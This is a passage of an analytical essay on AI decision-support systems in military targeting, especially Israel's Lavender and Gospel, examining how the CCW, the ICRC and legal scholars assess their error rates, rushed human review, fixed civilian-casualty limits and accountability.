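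Neither the experts' definition nor the new mandate, as Løvold and 日本時事新聞 describe it, covers decision-support systems. The mandate leaves the instrument's content open enough that a delegation could propose adding them. But any member can block the proposal, and governments that would not accept the word "negotiate" are unlikely to accept a broader subject. Adding decision support would also give the treaty's supporters another dispute to settle by 2028.

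### Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine also drew attention to AI in targeting. Blanchard and Bruun wrote in 2025 that policymakers increasingly saw military AI as more than autonomous weapons, "not least" because of interest in the reported use of decision-support systems in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Of the nine sources in their footnote, at least four are about Ukraine and two are by Abraham (the Lavender report and a later Guardian article written with Harry Davies).

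This is the best evidence that the Lavender report helped widen the policy debate, though it is the judgement of two well-informed researchers rather than a measurement, and they also partly credit Ukraine. They rely on the Lavender report for their description of Where's Daddy?, so it gave them details as well as a general example.

The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, two days before the experts' March session, so it cannot explain anything that happened in 2024 or 2025. Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is more than twice the average daily rate the Israeli army reported for the first 35 days in Gaza, although the two forces are hardly comparable. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing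 American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

The Minab strike raises the same question as the Lavender report: whether anyone properly checked a target before the attack. It also makes the influence of Abraham's reports harder to trace, because when van Rooijen spoke of "AI in the targeting cycle" in November 2026, she could have been thinking of Iran, Ukraine or Gaza. Rohrbach, writing the same week, still used Lavender as his example of a hasty check, probably because an officer had told Abraham how long he spent on each name and what he looked for. No comparable account from Minab had become as well known.

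Neither war led delegates to include decision-support systems in the CCW's definition of autonomous weapons. They settled the definition in September 2026, more than two years after the Lavender report and six months after the Minab strike, so a lack of examples was probably not the reason they left these systems out.

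## How do the Red Cross and legal scholars use the reports?

### The Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to protect people in armed conflict, began working on decision-support systems before Abraham wrote about them. His reports could have given it examples, but they did not introduce it to the subject. The ICRC held expert workshops on these systems in November 2022 and published on them in October 2023, the month before the Gospel report.

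The ICRC has not acknowledged using Abraham's reports. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, covers AI decision support at length without mentioning the Gospel, Lavender, Israel or Abraham. Its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI do not mention them either. The ICRC probably leaves them out because it is neutral and needs armies' cooperation to reach prisoners and the wounded. Outside contributors to the ICRC's blog can discuss the Israeli systems, but their views are their own.

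Even so, much of the submission fits what the officers told Abraham. The ICRC warns that someone might launch an attack solely on a system's output, as a "human rubber stamp". Abraham had used "rubber stamp" a year earlier, but the phrase is common and the ICRC cites its own 2024 report for the point. Several of its 16 recommendations would rule out practices that the officers described:

- Users must check an output against all other reasonably available intelligence, and must never make it the sole basis for a legal assessment.
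- Developers should retest a system if its intended use changes or if someone modifies it in a way that alters its effects. Lowering Lavender's threshold would probably count.
- Armed forces should consider "tactical patience", which can mean slowing down on purpose to leave time for deliberation.
- States must review the legality of a decision-support system if it forms part of the process in which they expect to use a weapon.

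The ICRC does not oppose these tools in general. It says they could reduce civilian harm, for example by tracking where civilians are, if armies design and use them well.

In October 2026 Laurent Gisel, the head of the ICRC's legal warfare team, told a reporter that armies were creating targets faster and attacking them sooner, and that people trust systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry. *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) puts these remarks beside the reporter's own incorrect claim that the Israel Defense Forces told journalists they had not thoroughly vetted Lavender's lists. Anonymous officers said this, and the army denies it.

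### What one error in ten means

Legal scholars have been much more direct. In *The 'Need' for Speed*, published the day after the Lavender report, Bo and Dorsey (2024) argued that an army using a system with 90 per cent accuracy knows in advance that one in ten of the people or objects the system picks will not be a legitimate target. In *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, Andersin (2025) calculates that 10 per cent of 37,000 people is 3,700.

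A system can make that many mistakes and still be right about nearly every civilian. If Lavender scored all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and 33,300 of the people it marked were militants, then it wrongly marked about one in 600 of the other residents. One in ten names on its list would still be wrong, because militants are a small part of the population.

The calculation does show that a name on the list was weak evidence by itself. The law sets no maximum error rate. Michael Schmitt, a law professor who has taught at American military colleges, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that an attacker needs reasonable grounds to believe that a target is lawful. But Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett point out in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that in cases of doubt the attacker must presume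 that a person is a civilian. A commander who knew of the reported error rate knew that the list probably contained thousands of civilians, and so had a strong reason to check each name.

Andersin acknowledges that she can call the 3,700 marked people "unlawfully targeted" only by assuming that the army attacked everyone on the list. Nobody outside the army knows how many it attacked, so her calculation does not show how many civilians the army killed by mistake.

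The rate, which comes from anonymous sources, is also uncertain. If the sample of "several hundred" was 300 people, sampling error alone gives a plausible range of about 7 to 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,150 people. More seriously, the check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, and not everyone affiliated with Hamas is a lawful target. A civil servant on its payroll might have counted as a correct identification, so the share of people who were not lawful targets could have been well above one in ten.

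### What can an officer check in 20 seconds?

A good check would have removed many of these errors before an attack. B. checked that the target was a man, which would have caught a woman marked by mistake but not a man wrongly marked as a member of an armed group.

Schmitt objects that critics have taken the 20 seconds out of context. He says that reviewing Lavender's output is one of several steps, and that the time an officer needs depends on the target. An officer can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, for example.

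This is right about targeting in general, but it does little to defend what B. described. According to the sources, no other identity check followed for supposed junior militants. Schmitt also accepts that verifying someone who may be taking part in hostilities but is not in a firefight at the time requires far more effort. A man at home with his family is much closer to that case than to the rocket launcher example.

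The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, so it matters how much more checking the army could have done. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At ten minutes a name, 100 officers would need about eight working days. The army has not said how many officers it had for this work, and it could not have put every other task aside. Still, ten minutes does not look impossible for a large intelligence service, particularly when many of the targets posed no immediate threat. Andersin quotes an Israeli military official who said in 2023 that human review took "a few more minutes" after the software had finished.

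Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva that June, argues that an army cannot excuse a failure to take precautions by citing time pressure it created by deliberately shortening verification.

Many of the scholars attribute hasty approvals to automation bias. Andersin cites research in which AI suggestions misled doctors reading mammograms, and other work that found the bias is stronger when time is short. Bo and Dorsey add action bias, the tendency to act even when waiting would be better, which a constant supply of new targets could encourage. Schmitt also sees the opposite risk. In his experience, people in combat often trust their instincts over a machine, and may ignore good information as a result.

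Automation bias probably explains some of what happened, but less than the literature suggests. According to Abraham's sources, the army measured the error rate and then authorised officers to adopt the lists without looking at the raw intelligence. The ICRC recommends training users to recognise the bias, but this would not help an officer much if his superiors wanted more targets and did not ask him to check them properly.

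### Can an army fix the number of civilian deaths in advance?

The proportionality test weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. A limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant sets a fixed figure for the harm and uses the militant's rank as a proxy for the advantage.

A target's rank is a poor substitute for assessing the military advantage of a strike. Suppose two junior militants are in separate buildings, each with 15 civilians inside. One is asleep and has no part in any planned operation, while the other is directing rocket fire. Killing the second would bring a much greater advantage, but a limit of 15 civilian deaths per junior militant would allow both strikes.

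Andersin concludes that a predetermined number cannot determine whether an attack is proportionate, because the judgement depends on the circumstances and there is no common unit for comparing civilian lives with military advantage. Bo and Dorsey make the same objection to the limit of 20 and quote an officer who told Abraham that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist".

A fixed limit on civilian deaths can also weaken precautions. Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that an army must exhaust its options for reducing harm before and during the proportionality assessment. If an officer expects 12 deaths and could reduce them to two by waiting until morning, the law requires him to wait if that is feasible, but under a limit of 15 he may see no need to. Dorsey traces this reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War, decades before Lavender.

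The strongest reply is that the number could be a ceiling. A commander can forbid subordinates to approve any strike above it without permission and still require them to weigh each strike below it. Such a limit would restrain them, and unlimited discretion might be worse. Andersin cites a 2020 experiment in which academic and military experts could not agree on the maximum acceptable loss of civilian life. Officers under pressure would presumably differ at least as much. The army says it assesses each strike individually.

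This is a good defence of limits on civilian deaths, but Abraham's sources described something closer to a standing permission to strike whenever the expected deaths fell within the limit. One officer said that for junior targets the only question was whether the expected collateral damage allowed an attack on the building. The army could support its account with records of officers refusing strikes below the limit because the target was not worth even two or three civilian lives, but it has not published any.

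Even if an army assesses each strike carefully, it can miss the total harm when it has thousands of targets. If it carries out 2,000 strikes and expects five civilian deaths in each, it expects 10,000 deaths in total, although no officer has approved more than five at a time. Dorsey and Moffett say AI may produce more targets without making targeting more accurate.

Andersin notes that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies to military operations as a whole, not only to individual attacks. A commander who sees civilian deaths mounting could therefore have to change how his forces operate, even if each strike looked acceptable. She also says that the more accepted reading assesses military advantage from an attack as a whole, not from its isolated parts. It would be inconsistent to count the advantage across the whole attack but the deaths one house at a time. The scope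 of constant care is unsettled, however, so this is more a promising argument than an established limit.

### Who would answer for a wrongful strike?

Suppose that Lavender marks a civilian, an officer approves the name in 20 seconds, and the army bombs the man's home. At least four parties could bear some responsibility:

- **The analyst** made the last identity check. But the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an analyst who followed the procedure and thought that nine names in ten were right may not have had it.
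- **The commander** has the clearest duties, because precautions and proportionality bind those who plan or decide on attacks. In the Galić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Dorsey and Moffett say that relying on AI does not absolve commanders.
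- **The developer** may have chosen the training data or judged the error rate acceptable. Klaudia Klonowska, in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), argues that scholars have largely overlooked engineers, whose role international law does not currently account for.
- **The state** is responsible for its armed forces even when soldiers exceed their orders, as Schmitt reminds Israel. This is often easier to establish than individual guilt, but it sends nobody to prison.

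If the sources are right, the most responsible people seem to be the commanders who accepted the error rate, dropped the review of raw intelligence and set the limits on civilian deaths. They made the general decisions, and had more time for them than B. had for each name.

Nominal human approval makes it harder to hold the people involved to account. The analyst can say the army told him to trust the list, the commander can say an analyst had verified the target, and the developer can say the software only made a recommendation. Each would be partly right. If a weapon had chosen the target by itself, investigators would look first at whoever deployed it. Here they would find that a junior officer with formal authority had approved the target while knowing almost nothing about him.

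Andersin warns that investigators will struggle to trace an error if nobody can reconstruct why the software gave a man a high score. They would need records of the score, the threshold, what the officer saw and how long he looked at it.

Governments may not volunteer even basic facts, as the Pentagon's long silence about the Minab strike suggests.

### Is the fault in the software or in the orders?

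Schmitt sees nothing inherently unlawful in the Gospel or Lavender. If the reports are true, he thinks the problem is misuse. He argues that both systems can help analysts find relevant intelligence they might otherwise miss, and that in some circumstances failing to use them could breach the duty to take precautions. But he finds it "especially troubling" that some analysts reportedly accepted whatever the systems generated.

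Taylor Kate Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, put much more weight on the system. Their June 2026 paper, *Automating civilian harm*, concludes that Lavender's use violates humanitarian law. They discussed the paper with the German site netzpolitik.org in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Rehak says that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, which means it was trained with a set of confirmed militants but no matching set of confirmed civilians. A high score therefore means that someone resembles a militant in the data, which could also be true of a relative or neighbour.

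Andersin points to a similar weakness, citing a 2021 assessment which reported that the Israeli army lacked data to teach its algorithms what was not a target. She focuses on the commanders who have to use the output, and wants them to understand the technology better and take more time. She also suggests that armies may need to restrict such systems where many civilians are present.

Bo and Dorsey moved somewhat closer to blaming the technology. In 2024 they wrote that very fast decisions threaten precautions whether or not an army uses AI. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) challenged the assumption that these tools merely assist people, arguing that they are increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets and could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

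Imagining that clerks had compiled the same list by hand, with the same error rate, helps separate the two explanations. The 20-second check and the fixed limits on civilian deaths would be just as objectionable, so the fault for those is in the orders. But clerks could hardly have scored most of Gaza's population, and with fewer names there would have been less pressure to rush. The training data and the threshold belong to both explanations, because people chose them and then built them into the software.

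Some commentary confuses the AI system's role with that of the commanders. Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog, wrote that "the system accepted" 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking fighter, but Abraham's sources said commanders accepted them.

### How much do the arguments depend on anonymous sources?

Schmitt is the most explicit about what he does not know. He says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the army uses the systems and relies on media reports, explanations of the systems, his own experience and conversations with targeting experts. He therefore discusses the systems in the abstract. But he also states flatly that Lavender has no predictive function and produces no suggested kill lists, which is the army's version and is contradicted by the officers. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* likewise defends the army by describing its procedures, including later review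 by legal advisers, but such a description cannot show whether officers followed them.

Bo and Dorsey, writing within a day, mostly described the claims as "reported" and asked whether compliance was possible under the conditions described. Andersin warns that the reporting is limited and hard to verify, but she is not always that cautious. At one point she writes that a tenth of the marked people were "in reality" not military targets. She also says that the Gospel calculates expected casualties, whereas Schmitt says that neither system does.

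Woodcock and Rehak reach the firmest conclusion and so depend most on the testimony. Rehak credits independent journalism for much of what is known about Lavender's data. Woodcock says that everyone above the threshold "becomes a target for military strikes", which is a little stronger than the sources' account, in which an officer still had to approve each name.

If the officers told Abraham the truth, the army appears to have broken the law in many of its strikes on junior militants in the first weeks, though that doesn't mean every use of Lavender was unlawful. Schmitt himself calls the +972 accounts "exceptionally troubling" if taken at face value, so he and the army's critics may disagree more about the facts than about the law.
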